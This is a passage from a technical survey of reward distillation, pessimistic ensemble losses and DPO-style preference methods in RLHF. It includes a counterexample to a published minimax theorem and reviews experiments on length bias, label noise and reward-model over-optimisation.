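The first two terms are the policy's gain in reward over the reference policy. Using the gain removes the constant $c(x)$ that comparisons leave undetermined, so a reward model doesn't count as the worst just because all its scores are low. The reference policy has zero gain under every reward model and incurs no penalty, so the best policy has an objective value of at least zero.

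If the set contains only one reward model $r$, the best policy is the RLHF optimum $\pi_r$. Substituting its formula into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\beta\log Z(x)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]\big]=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_r)\big].$$

This is the forward KL divergence, with the two policies in the opposite order from the RLHF penalty. It averages over the reference policy's responses, so it is large when a policy almost never gives responses that the reference policy often gives.

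By Theorem 2 of Fisch and colleagues, the policy to choose among the RLHF optima for reward models $r_1,\dots,r_K$ is the one with the smallest forward KL divergence from the reference policy. By the formula above, this is the optimum for the reward model that predicts the smallest improvement.

Since the candidate policies can't be computed for text, training uses a loss that approximates the rule:

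$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{pdistill}}(\theta)=\min_{i}\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{distill}}(r_i,\pi_\theta)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big].$$

The first term is small if the policy fits at least one of the reward models, and the second, a forward KL term, favours policies near the reference. Up to a constant, the KL term is the average of $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the reference policy's responses. Minimising it is therefore ordinary supervised fine-tuning on responses that can be sampled from the reference policy before training starts. In practice, Fisch and colleagues take the minimum separately for each mini-batch, so the policy can fit one reward model in one batch and a different one in the next.

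### Where the proof fails

The objective fixes a policy and then takes the worst reward model for it. The proof of Theorem 2 reverses this order by finding the best policy for each reward model and then taking the reward model with the lowest result. In general, the reversed problem has a value at least as high, because the policy can be tailored to a known reward model.

Minimax theorems give conditions under which the two values are equal. The usual conditions are that the objective is concave in the policy and convex in the reward, that the sets of policies and rewards are both convex, and that at least one of these sets is compact. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. The objective here is concave in the policy and linear in the reward, so it meets the first condition, but a list of two or more different reward models is not a convex set.

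A prompt with two responses shows the problem. Let the reference policy give each response a probability of 0.5, let $\beta=1$, and suppose one reward model scores the responses (1, 0) and the other (0, 1). The two RLHF optima are mirror images with the same forward KL divergence, so Theorem 2 allows either.

| Policy | Worst-case gain | KL penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
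| Theorem 2 (0.731, 0.269) | −0.231 | 0.111 | −0.342 |

Moving towards either response loses reward under one of the models and adds a penalty, so the reference policy is the true optimum. The policy from Theorem 2 has a value of 0.120 under the reward model it was chosen for but −0.342 under the other, so the theorem is false as stated.

The rule does give the right answer if the chosen policy gains no more under its own reward model than under any of the others. For example, if two reward models score a pair of responses (1, 0) and (2, 0), the rule picks the optimal policy for the first model, and that policy gains more under the second. The rule can handle reward models that give the same response the higher score but by different margins. It can fail when the models differ on which response scores higher, and such differences are the main reason to use more than one reward model.

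The practical loss has the same weakness. In the example, let $a$ be the log-odds of the first response. The loss is

$$\min\big\{(1-a)^2,\,(1+a)^2\big\}+\gamma\log\cosh(a/2).$$

At the reference policy, $a=0$, the first term falls with a slope of 2 in both directions while the second is flat, so the reference policy is a local maximum of the loss however large $\gamma$ is. At $\gamma=1$, the loss is lowest when the first response has a probability of 0.71 or 0.29. Fisch and colleagues used values of $\gamma$ between 0.0001 and 0.01. With $\gamma$ that small, the policy in this example would end up almost exactly at one of the two RLHF optima.

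### Allowing mixtures of reward models

The theorem can be repaired by adding every mixture $r_w=\sum_i w_i r_i$ to the set, with non-negative weights that sum to one. This doesn't change the original problem, because a policy's gain under a mixture is the weighted average of its gains under the members, so it can't be lower than the lowest of those gains. The set is now convex, which makes the exchange valid for a finite number of responses. The corrected rule is to find the RLHF optimum for every mixture and choose the one closest to the reference policy in forward KL divergence. In the example, the equal mixture scores both responses 0.5, so its optimum is the reference policy.

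Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, make a similar exchange but state the condition it needs. They add each reward model's loss on the preference data to the objective, rather than limiting the set of models, so that models which fit the data badly are less likely to be the minimum. They assume the class of reward models is compact and the objective is "convex-like" on it, which holds for convex classes such as linear models. Under these assumptions, they prove that solving the exchanged problem also solves the original one. A list of conflicting reward models, as in the example, does not satisfy these assumptions.

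Mixtures would also be easy to add to the practical loss. Every reward model's scores are already stored, so finding the mixture that best fits the policy is a small least-squares problem with one weight per model. With mixtures included, the loss in the example would be zero at the reference policy.

Without mixtures, the ensemble loss is a heuristic, and only experiments can show whether it is useful. In Fisch and colleagues' summarisation experiments, it beat DPO and IPO when the preference data favoured short summaries.

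### A single reward model with a margin of error

The version with one reward model doesn't have this problem. Proposition 4 of Fisch and colleagues starts from a policy that minimises $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{pdistill}}$ and calls its remaining distillation loss $\lambda$. No other policy with a distillation loss of at most $\lambda$ can be closer to the reference policy in forward KL divergence, because its total loss would then be lower. Each policy within this limit is the RLHF optimum for some reward in

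$$\mathcal S_\gamma=\Big\{\tilde r:\;\mathbb{E}_\rho\Big[\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\tilde r(x,y_1)+\tilde r(x,y_2)\big)^2\Big]\le\lambda\Big\}.$$

With one reward model, $\mathcal S_\gamma$ is the set of rewards that nearly agree with it on the pairs. The average of two such rewards also stays within the limit on disagreement, so the set is convex and the exchange works. With several reward models, $\mathcal S_\gamma$ is a union of such sets, which is usually not convex.

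Suppose there are two equally likely responses with scores of 1 and 0, and $\beta=\gamma=1$. Plain distillation gives the better response a probability of 0.731, and the pessimistic loss gives it 0.710. The pessimistic policy is the RLHF optimum for a reward gap of 0.895, the smallest in $\mathcal S_\gamma$, where gaps range from 0.895 to 1.105.

The forward KL term matters more when responses are missing from the pairs. In the earlier three-response example, pairs of A and B alone left the probability of C undetermined, but a very small $\gamma$ is enough to determine it. Among the zero-loss policies, the one closest to the reference in forward KL divergence gives C its reference probability of 0.2. This policy has a higher $J$ than the reference policy but a lower one than the RLHF optimum. It is also the worst-case optimum. Since C could have any reward, giving it a probability above or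 below 0.2 could lose an unlimited amount of reward.

However, the margin of error in $\mathcal S_\gamma$ depends on how often each pair occurs in the distillation data, not on how much the reward model learned about that pair from people. If a response appears often in the pairs, its score has little room to vary, even if that score is a guess. The result also assumes that the policy can be any distribution, but the implicit rewards that a real network can express may not form a convex set.

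### Pessimistic DPO

Fisch and colleagues also add the forward KL term to DPO:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{pdpo}}(\theta)=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big].$$

The set of plausible rewards now contains every reward whose loss on the labels is within some $\lambda$ of the lowest possible. The logistic loss is convex in the reward, so this set is convex too if the policy can be any distribution. It includes finite rewards, since widening an already large reward gap barely lowers the DPO loss.

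They calculate the effect on a single labelled pair, estimating the KL term from its two responses and holding the winner's probability fixed. The optimal gap in implicit reward is then $\log(\beta/\gamma-1)$, or about 2.2 at $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.01$, whereas under plain DPO it is infinite. Like IPO's target, this gap is the same for every pair, but pessimistic DPO is less sensitive to extra comparisons. In a synthetic test with three responses, adding the comparison between the best and the worst, which shrinks IPO's gaps, barely changed pessimistic DPO's probabilities.

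Liu and colleagues derive nearly the same loss. They add to the DPO loss $\eta\beta$ times the average of $-\log\pi_\theta$ on responses from a baseline policy, where $\eta$ is the weight of the reward term in their objective. If the baseline is the reference policy, this is pessimistic DPO with $\gamma=\eta\beta$. In their experiments, they instead used the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline. For two models with about 7 billion parameters each, GPT-4 preferred the version trained with this loss to the DPO version in 56% and 54% of comparisons. Each figure comes from only 150 examples, so chance could explain both.

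### Averages and minimums in reinforcement learning

Work on reinforcement learning usually combines the reward models before training the policy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to do this for each response: take the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Each produces an ordinary reward, so there is no need to exchange the maximum and minimum, and distillation could use the combined scores too. In the two-response example, the average is (0.5, 0.5) and the minimum is (0, 0), and both lead to the reference policy.

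Distilling from the average score is equivalent to averaging the losses for the separate reward models, because disagreement between the models only adds a constant to the squared loss, as random noise in the rewards does. Replacing the minimum in the ensemble loss with an average would therefore train the policy towards the RLHF optimum for the average reward.

Taking the lowest score for each response is more pessimistic than the objective of Fisch and colleagues, because the lowest score can come from a different reward model for each response. It also requires the models' scores to have the same zero point. If the second model in the example scored the responses (10, 11) instead of (0, 1), its preference would be the same, but the minimum would be (1, 0) and the second model would have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues address this by adding a small term to the reward-model loss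 that pulls the sum of each pair's rewards towards zero.

Experiments have given mixed results for the minimum. Coste and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with PPO and used a larger reward model in place of human judges. Both the minimum and the variance penalty prevented over-optimisation when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used real human preferences, found that the minimum performed worse than the average, the median and the average minus one standard deviation.

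Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula that connects these rules:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=-\beta\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_i e^{-r_i(x,y)/\beta}\Big).$$

The formula approaches the average score when $\beta$ is large and the minimum when $\beta$ is small. If four models score a response 1 and a fifth scores it −1, the average is 0.6, and the formula gives 0.18 at $\beta=1$ and −0.84 at $\beta=0.1$. For small ensembles, Hahami and colleagues recommend an approximation, the average minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. This approximation can be much too pessimistic at the penalty strengths common in practice. At $\beta=0.1$ it gives −3.4, far below the lowest score.

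DPO can take a minimum over several policies without an explicit reward model. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, train several policies on separate parts of the preference data and give each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability any of them gives it, after a correction for each prompt. For a finite set of prompts and responses, they prove a guarantee that requires the data to cover only the policy used for comparison. Generating text takes more computation, because exact sampling means drawing responses from one policy until one is accepted, which takes more attempts the less the policies agree.

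None of these rules corrects an error that all the reward models share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when $n$ unbiased reward models are averaged, the gap between the policy's true reward and that of the best policy shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$. If the models have a common bias, however, the policy converges to the optimum for the biased reward. Eisenstein and colleagues saw such biases in practice. Even with ensembles, training for factual accuracy made summaries too short, and training for overall quality made them too long. Ensembles of separately pretrained models did better than ensembles that shared a pretrained model, though they took much more compute to train. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that estimating the risk from a shared error requires information from outside the ensemble.

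## Offline experiments: distillation against other supervised methods

Fisch and colleagues tested their single-model and ensemble losses on preference data with a known length bias. People who compare texts often favour the longer one, and a model trained on their choices can learn to write at length even when that doesn't improve the text. The researchers controlled how often the longer text won so they could see which methods learned the bias.

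### A known length bias

The task was to summarise Reddit posts. Fisch and colleagues first trained a reward model, the oracle, on human comparisons of summaries. They used the oracle both to relabel every pair and, later, to grade the trained policies. After relabelling, the longer summary won in 61% of pairs. They then selected seven training sets of 30,000 pairs, in which the longer summary won in 20% to 80% of pairs, in steps of 10 percentage points. Every label still agreed with the oracle, so length was a misleading clue only because of how the pairs were selected.

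All the reward models and policies started from PaLM-2-XS, a small Google language model from 2023. The policies trained first on human-written summaries, then on the pairs for about five passes. For DPO and the distillation methods, the researchers tried seven values of $\beta$ on a validation set, and they tuned IPO similarly. Single distillation used one reward model, trained on the same 30,000 pairs. For the ensemble, they drew five subsets of those pairs, in which the longer summary was preferred in 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of cases, and trained a reward model on each.

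When the longer summary won in at most half of the training pairs, single and ensemble distillation both beat DPO and IPO by statistically significant margins, and the ensemble generally did best. These training sets are hard because the oracle tends to favor longer summaries. When the longer summary won in more than 60% of the pairs, single distillation did best and significantly beat DPO and IPO. Pessimistic DPO, which has no separate reward model, did no better than the distillation methods, so most of the gain probably comes from the reward model.

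The ensemble may have succeeded because its members had different length biases. During training, Fisch and colleagues recorded which reward model best matched the policy on each example. When the policy was trained on data where shorter summaries usually won, the best match was often a reward model trained on data where longer ones usually won, and vice versa. An ensemble of checkpoints from one reward model's training run, all trained on the same data, brought no gain.

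The form of the loss suggests why the policy matched the opposite bias. At the start of training all implicit rewards are zero, so the ensemble loss selects the reward model with the smallest score differences on the batch. Suppose the better summary in a pair is the shorter one and should score 1 point higher. A reward model that adds half a point for brevity scores it 1.5 points higher, and one that adds half a point for length scores it 0.5 points higher. Their initial losses are 2.25 and 0.25, so the ensemble loss selects the second model. On data where longer summaries usually win, the same rule selects a reward model that favours brevity. The oracle does not favour brevity, which would explain why the ensemble lost its lead on that data.

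To build such an ensemble, the developer has to know which feature is misleading. Rebalancing also reduces the available training data. In the most biased set, the longer summary won in only 6,000 pairs, so a subset where it wins 80% of the time can hold at most 7,500 pairs without repeats. The comparison did not include DPO trained on a rebalanced subset, so some of the ensemble's advantage over DPO may come from the rebalancing.

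The significance tests account for the limited number of test prompts but not for differences between training runs. Fisch and colleagues tested different random seeds only in pilot studies because training took so much compute. At the speed they report, each policy took about 28 hours on 32 Google TPU chips.

Since the oracle is known exactly, the experiment is good evidence that distillation handles this kind of biased selection better than DPO and IPO. It may slightly overstate distillation's advantage, because the learned reward models had the same architecture as the oracle and could represent its preferences well. The experiment doesn't show whether reinforcement learning would reach the same policy as distillation, because Fisch and colleagues trained no policy by reinforcement learning and measured the oracle's reward, not the RLHF objective under the learned reward model. If the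 learned reward model is wrong, one of these measures can rise while the other falls.

### The same methods on ordinary data

Fisch and colleagues also trained on Anthropic's Helpfulness dialogues without adding any bias. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared the answers.

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble distillation against the fine-tuned model | 65.8% | 1.3% | 32.9% |
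| Single distillation against the fine-tuned model | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
| DPO against the fine-tuned model | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble distillation against DPO | 49.7% | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| Single distillation against DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |

Single distillation and DPO tied in head-to-head comparisons. Distinguishing the ensemble's 2.8-point lead over DPO from chance at the 5% significance level would take about 4,700 comparisons. On ordinary data, then, the extra reward model helped little or not at all.

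### Scores against rankings of the same responses

In the Helpfulness test, DPO learned from the dataset's own labels and distillation learned from a reward model's scores, so the two methods differed in their source of information as well as their loss. Mao and colleagues removed the difference in source when they tested value-based calibration in 2024. A reward model scored responses sampled from the fine-tuned model. Value-based calibration trained on these scores, while DPO and two older methods, SLiC and RRHF, trained on the ranking the scores implied.

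The policy was Pythia, an open model, with 2.8 billion parameters, and the tasks were Anthropic's dialogues and the Reddit summaries. Three kinds of judge compared value-based calibration with DPO:

| Judge | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Public reward model | 58.7% wins, 41.3% losses | 56.4% wins, 43.6% losses |
| GPT-4 | Lead of 6.5 points | Lead of 20.9 points |
| Two PhD students | 37.5% wins, 30.5% losses | 45.5% wins, 28.5% losses |

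The GPT-4 figures are wins minus losses. The human comparison covered only 100 prompts, so value-based calibration's lead on dialogue could be due to chance. The public reward model's scores are also weak evidence, because it has the same architecture as the model that supplied the training scores and was trained on both datasets. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which none of the methods had been trained on, value-based calibration won 54.3% of comparisons with DPO and lost 37.8%.

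Mao and colleagues think the lead was larger on summaries because their reward model predicted 73.3% of human choices there, against 67.8% for dialogue. That is plausible, but the policy also learned from twice as many responses per prompt for summaries.

Value-based calibration also beat PPO in about 78% of comparisons on both tasks, as scored by the public reward model. PPO did worse than DPO in these experiments, which Mao and colleagues attribute partly to unstable training. The 78% win rate may therefore reflect a poor PPO run more than the strength of value-based calibration.

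Even the comparison with DPO does not isolate the benefit of using scores. Value-based calibration also divides the score differences by their spread and gives extra weight to badly fitted pairs, and DPO did neither. Mao and colleagues tuned the penalty strength for their own method and apparently used the same value for DPO.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* reports that, in early papers, this loss performed similarly to or better than DPO and PPO. A much larger test in 2025 was less favourable. Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods: DPO, SimPO (a relative of DPO that drops the reference policy and divides log-probabilities by length), their own QRPO, and offline REBEL. With a fixed reference policy and a fixed dataset, REBEL's loss is the plain distillation loss. All four methods used scores from the same reward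 model, ArmoRM, but DPO and SimPO used them only to rank the responses. For each method, the researchers ran the same search over learning rates, penalty strengths and ways of collecting the responses, and used a validation set to choose which model to keep.

The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions with an automatic judge, after a correction for length.

| Model and training data | DPO | SimPO | Distillation (REBEL) | QRPO |
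|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |

Distillation matched DPO in one row and did worse in the other three. Sun and colleagues also found that a squared loss performed worse than well-tuned DPO. These results give no sign that training on score differences is generally better than training on the ranking once DPO gets a fair amount of tuning.

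Distillation also improved results less than DPO and QRPO did on LeetCode programming problems. The reward there is the share of tests that a program passes, so an inaccurate reward model can't be the whole explanation. Distillation raised the average pass rate from 20.9% to 26.1%, DPO to 30.2% and QRPO to 32.7%. The standard deviations for the three trained models were between 1.0 and 1.8 points. Matrenok and colleagues blame the use of pairs, which fix only the difference between two responses.

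The scale of the scores may also matter. On Magpie-Air, distillation raised the Llama model's average ArmoRM score from 0.152 to 0.194. When two responses' scores differ by 0.04, distillation trains the difference in their log-ratios toward 0.4 at $\beta=0.1$ and toward about 13 at $\beta=0.003$. The experiments use both values of $\beta$. DPO ignores the size of the score difference, so a developer can switch reward models without adjusting $\beta$ to the new model's scale.

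Distillation's one clear advantage in this test was in length bias. For the best Llama models on Magpie-Air, Matrenok and colleagues plotted each response's implicit reward against its length relative to other answers to the same prompt. The implicit reward rose with length for DPO and SimPO, but showed no such trend for distillation and QRPO. ArmoRM's training included a correction for length bias, and they suspect that converting its scores to labels loses this correction, since even a tiny lead then counts as a full win. This fits the results of Fisch and colleagues, and in both cases the benefit depends on a reward model that is less biased than the labels.

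### Flipped labels

Besides biased selection, preference data can contain errors. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested several methods with labels flipped at random. They used a "golden" reward model built on Mistral-7B to relabel Anthropic's dialogues and evaluate the results, much as Fisch and colleagues used their oracle. The policies were Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters, and the separate reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as they did.

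Their method, DP3O, adds the DPO loss to a distillation loss that uses the Bernoulli distance. They also ran iterative DPO, which generates new responses in three rounds and labels them with the learned reward model. Each win rate below averages two comparisons, one against the model before preference training and one against the preferred responses in the dataset.

| Method | Correct labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Training time (hours) |
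|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 |
| DPO with a correction for noise | 58.3% | 55.0% | 37.1% | 0.91 |
| Single distillation, squared loss | 64.6% | 55.3% | 37.8% | 1.54 |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, third round | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 |

With correct labels, single distillation led DPO by only 1.3 points, similar to its lead on the Helpfulness data. With 30% of the labels flipped, the lead grew to 6.1 points, though the simpler noise correction improved on DPO by nearly as much without a reward model. With 45% flipped, the labels carry so little information that no offline method did well.

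A further experiment suggests why. The researchers trained a DPO policy and a separate reward model, both with the same underlying network, on randomly flipped labels. The DPO policy memorised them completely, while the reward model did no better than guessing. A reward model that can't memorise errors filters some of them out before distillation starts. This helps only if the policy is then trained to place the right amount of confidence in the reward model's scores. Iterative DPO turns the reward model's small preferences into definite labels, and at 45% noise it made the policy far worse than before training.

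With correct labels, DP3O was 4.7 points behind iterative DPO, although the paper describes the two as comparable. DP3O's lead over the squared loss could come from the different distance or the added labels, and the comparison does not separate their effects.

Single distillation gave mixed results on larger models with real preference data. After training on UltraFeedback, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 16.6% on AlpacaEval 2 with distillation and 15.1% with DPO, again after the correction for length. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 17.3% with distillation and 18.2% with DPO. DP3O had the highest score on both models, with 17.6% on Mistral and 19.3% on Llama 3.

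### Related losses with different targets

Some methods described as reward distillation do not use the distillation loss in this report's theorem, so their results are only indirect evidence about it. The best-known is direct reward distillation and policy optimization (DRDO), which Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024) present in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*. DRDO gives the policy a second output layer that predicts a reward, and fits differences between these predictions to a reward model's score differences. A separate term trains the text probabilities on preference labels, with more weight on pairs that the policy distinguishes poorly. The reward model's scores therefore affect the generated text only through the layers that both outputs share. DRDO has no reference policy, and nothing ties its text probabilities to the RLHF optimum.

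Nath and colleagues report large gains for DRDO. They trained Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on the Reddit summaries and tested it on 1,000 news articles, with GPT-4o as the judge. DRDO beat DPO in 81% of comparisons and the ensemble distillation of Fisch and colleagues in 78%. The win rates hardly changed when they trained only on pairs that annotators had found easy, or only on hard ones. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, DRDO beat each of the other two methods in about 62% of comparisons.

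The news results are hard to reconcile with another comparison in the same paper. Human-written summaries won 52.8% of the time against DRDO, 54.4% against ensemble distillation and 58.5% against DPO. Under a Bradley–Terry model, these figures would imply that DRDO beats ensemble distillation about 52% of the time and DPO about 56%, far below the 78% and 81% from GPT-4o's judgments. The judge evidently did not apply a consistent scale, so the size of DRDO's lead is uncertain. In a third test on UltraFeedback, DRDO's average win rates were between 72% and 76% for the three largest models, but the judge was the reward model that DRDO had learned from.

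A small ablation shows that these results have little bearing on distillation. On 40 prompts, the full method beat a version without the preference term 90% to 10%, and a version without the reward term 85% to 15%. Training only the extra output layer was therefore a poor way to improve the text, as expected when the probabilities have no target of their own.

In *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025) help small models by adding to DPO a reward derived from a larger teacher's value function. The form of this reward leaves DPO's optimal policy unchanged. They report improvements across several benchmarks and model sizes.

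DDO-RM, which fits the policy to a moving target distribution over candidate responses, has had only a small test. Zhang and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on UltraFeedback with three random seeds, and measured how often the policy scored the preferred response higher in held-out pairs. DDO-RM averaged 56.0% and DPO 52.4%, while guessing would give 50%. The score was the average log-probability per token, which DDO-RM trains directly and DPO does not, so the measure favours DDO-RM. They did not evaluate the models' generated text. Zhang and colleagues call DPO an incomplete comparison because it does not use the reward model, and say that PPO with the same reward model, prompts and generation budget would be fairer.

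## Training runs that compare distillation with reinforcement learning

Distillation and reinforcement learning from the same reward model have the same theoretical optimum, but finite training runs can end far from that optimum and from each other. Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA have published the most detailed comparison. They used a large reward model as the ground truth for quality, so they could measure how well each method satisfied the preferences it was meant to learn.

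### NVIDIA's comparison with a known judge

The reward model was Nemotron-4-340B-RM, which has 340 billion parameters. The policies were Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, first fine-tuned on 100,000 responses from a large NVIDIA chat model. For each of 120,000 further prompts, the fine-tuned policy generated several responses and the reward model scored them. DPO and the other two-response methods then trained on the highest-scoring response and a random one. The online methods sampled four new responses per prompt from the policy during training.

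The table gives each trained model's win rate over its fine-tuned starting model, according to the judge. The 805 test prompts come from AlpacaEval, a different source from the training prompts. The distillation methods used four responses per prompt, though using two gave nearly the same results offline. "KL distance" is the form of RPO that compares two softmax distributions.

| Method | Source of the reward | 8B | 70B |
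|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, offline | Judge's labels | 71.6% | 82.2% |
| Squared distance, offline | Judge | 63.8% | 73.4% |
| KL distance, offline | Judge | 72.3% | 81.0% |
| Squared distance, online (RLOO) | Judge | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| KL distance, online | Judge | 77.9% | 85.5% |
| Squared distance, online (RLOO) | Learned | 56.7% | 53.8% |
| KL distance, online | Learned | 58.5% | 52.2% |

If the effective penalty were the same, the four distillation runs that use the judge's scores would all have the same ideal optimum, but at 70B their win rates range from 73.4% to 85.5%. Switching from the squared to the KL distance added 7.6 points with fixed responses (offline) and 9.4 with new ones (online). Switching from fixed to new responses added 2.7 points with the squared distance and 4.5 with the KL distance. At 8B, new responses added more, 11.0 and 5.6 points respectively. RLOO, a standard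 reinforcement learning method, did worse at 70B than DPO and offline distillation with the KL distance, both of which trained on a fixed dataset.

The 70B figures come from single runs, and Sun and colleagues stopped the online ones after at most 250 steps of 64 prompts, or about 13% of the dataset. Several RLOO runs crashed, while every run with the KL distance stayed stable. For the 8B online runs, the researchers also tuned the learning rate and repeated the best setting three times. The KL distance then led RLOO by only 3.1 points on AlpacaEval and 0.7 points on test prompts from the same source as the training prompts. Part of the large gap at 70B may therefore reflect a poor RLOO run.

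The methods also had different optima in practice, because Sun and colleagues tuned the penalty separately for each. In the 70B online runs, they tried effective penalties between 0.0001 and 0.001 for the KL distance, and between 0.001 and 0.03 for RLOO. A weaker penalty could explain a higher win rate by letting the policy move further, but their training curves are evidence against this. With the KL distance, the reward rose faster than with RLOO, and the KL divergence from the reference policy rose more slowly. A higher reward and a lower divergence give a higher $J$ at any positive $\beta$, so the KL distance was also ahead on the RLHF objective at the same step.

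This can happen because RLOO's estimate of the gradient of $J$, though unbiased, can still be noisy. Like the Bernoulli distance, the softmax keeps extreme rewards from dominating. Sun and colleagues compare its effect to the way GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group.

Refreshing an offline dataset a few times removed most of the advantage of online sampling. Sun and colleagues also ran three rounds with the KL distance at 70B. In each round, they used the latest policy as the new reference and to generate new responses.

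| Round | Offline KL distance | Online KL distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.3% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 92.2% | 93.8% |

Offline rounds are more efficient because the policy can generate all the responses in parallel before training starts. However, each reset of the reference weakens the penalty for diverging from the original model, so these gains do not show that either version came closer to the original RLHF optimum.

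### When the reward model is learned

In ordinary RLHF the true judge is a group of people, who can't score every response during training. Sun and colleagues simulated this situation by training a reward model on the judge's preference labels and using it for the online runs. Win rates fell to between 52% and 54% at 70B. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 1.8 points, so these models were barely distinguishable from the one they started from. During training the learned reward kept rising while the judge's reward fell.

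These win rates may even overstate how well the trained models would perform in practice. Sun and colleagues chose the best checkpoint of each run by the judge's average reward on validation prompts. A developer who could see only the learned reward would have had no reason to stop training before the judge's reward fell.

This failure limits distillation as much as reinforcement learning, because the online run with the squared distance is an instance of both methods. The KL distance uses a different loss but failed in the same way, since it also fits the policy to the learned reward. Offline distillation from this reward model would have the same target, though a fixed dataset and a short run might keep the policy from getting as close to it. Sun and colleagues did not test this, as all their offline distillation runs used the judge's own scores.

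DPO reached 82.2% with labels from the same judge, so the labels were informative enough to train a much better policy. The reward model may have learned less from these labels because of how the pairs were chosen. Each pair contrasted the best of several responses from the fine-tuned model with a random one from the same model. The training data therefore included few close comparisons between good responses, and none between responses from an improved policy. Sun and colleagues conclude that simply training a reward model on the preference dataset is probably not enough. They recommend repeated offline rounds with newly labelled responses when people supply the labels, and online training only when there is a strong reward model or a program that can check answers.

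### REBEL against PPO

REBEL's 2024 summarisation experiments come closer to a direct test of substitution, because Gao and colleagues used the same reward models for REBEL and PPO and reported both the reward and the KL divergence. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. They also tested DPO, which used the human preference data, and iterative DPO, which drew new pairs of summaries during training, as REBEL did, but used only the reward model's choice of the better summary.

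Gao and colleagues also brought REBEL closer to RLHF by subtracting from each reward 0.05 times the log-ratio between the current policy and the original model. If training converges, REBEL then reaches the RLHF optimum at $\beta=0.05$, the penalty strength they used for PPO. The last column of the table gives $J$ at this strength, calculated from their average rewards and divergences.

| Model | Method | Win rate | Reward | KL | $J$ at $\beta=0.05$ |
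|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.7% | 0.10 | 29.6 | −1.38 |
| 1.4B | Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 1.73 | 29.7 | 0.25 |
| 1.4B | PPO | 51.7% | 1.74 | 29.3 | 0.28 |
| 1.4B | REBEL | 55.1% | 1.84 | 32.6 | 0.21 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 53.7% | 2.40 | 64.3 | −0.82 |
| 2.8B | Iterative DPO | 63.1% | 2.37 | 28.1 | 0.97 |
| 2.8B | PPO | 67.4% | 2.37 | 27.2 | 1.01 |
| 2.8B | REBEL | 70.2% | 2.44 | 29.0 | 0.99 |

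REBEL has the highest win rate and reward at both sizes, but PPO is slightly ahead on $J$ because REBEL's higher reward came with a larger divergence. The differences in $J$ could be due to chance, given the variation between the three runs of each method. The experiment supports using REBEL in place of PPO here, but it doesn't show that REBEL optimises the RLHF objective better. Reward can be misleading on its own. At 2.8B, DPO has a slightly higher reward than PPO, but its $J$ is lower than the untrained model's value of −0.38.

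The values of $J$ are less certain because Gao and colleagues list a sampling temperature of 0.1, which makes a model choose its most likely tokens far more often than its probabilities imply. If they estimated the rewards and divergences from such samples, the results describe a narrower distribution than the policy in the objective.

A test of REBEL's step size $\eta$ shows how much a win rate can depend on where training stops. The extra penalty fixes the final optimum, so every value of $\eta$ has the same one. The runs with the 2.8B model still ended in very different places:

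| $\eta$ | Win rate | Reward | KL | $J$ at $\beta=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 55.5% | 1.37 | 10.4 | 0.85 |
| 0.7 | 59.9% | 1.60 | 14.2 | 0.89 |
| 1.0 | 70.2% | 2.44 | 29.0 | 0.99 |
| 2.0 | 62.5% | 1.76 | 16.9 | 0.92 |

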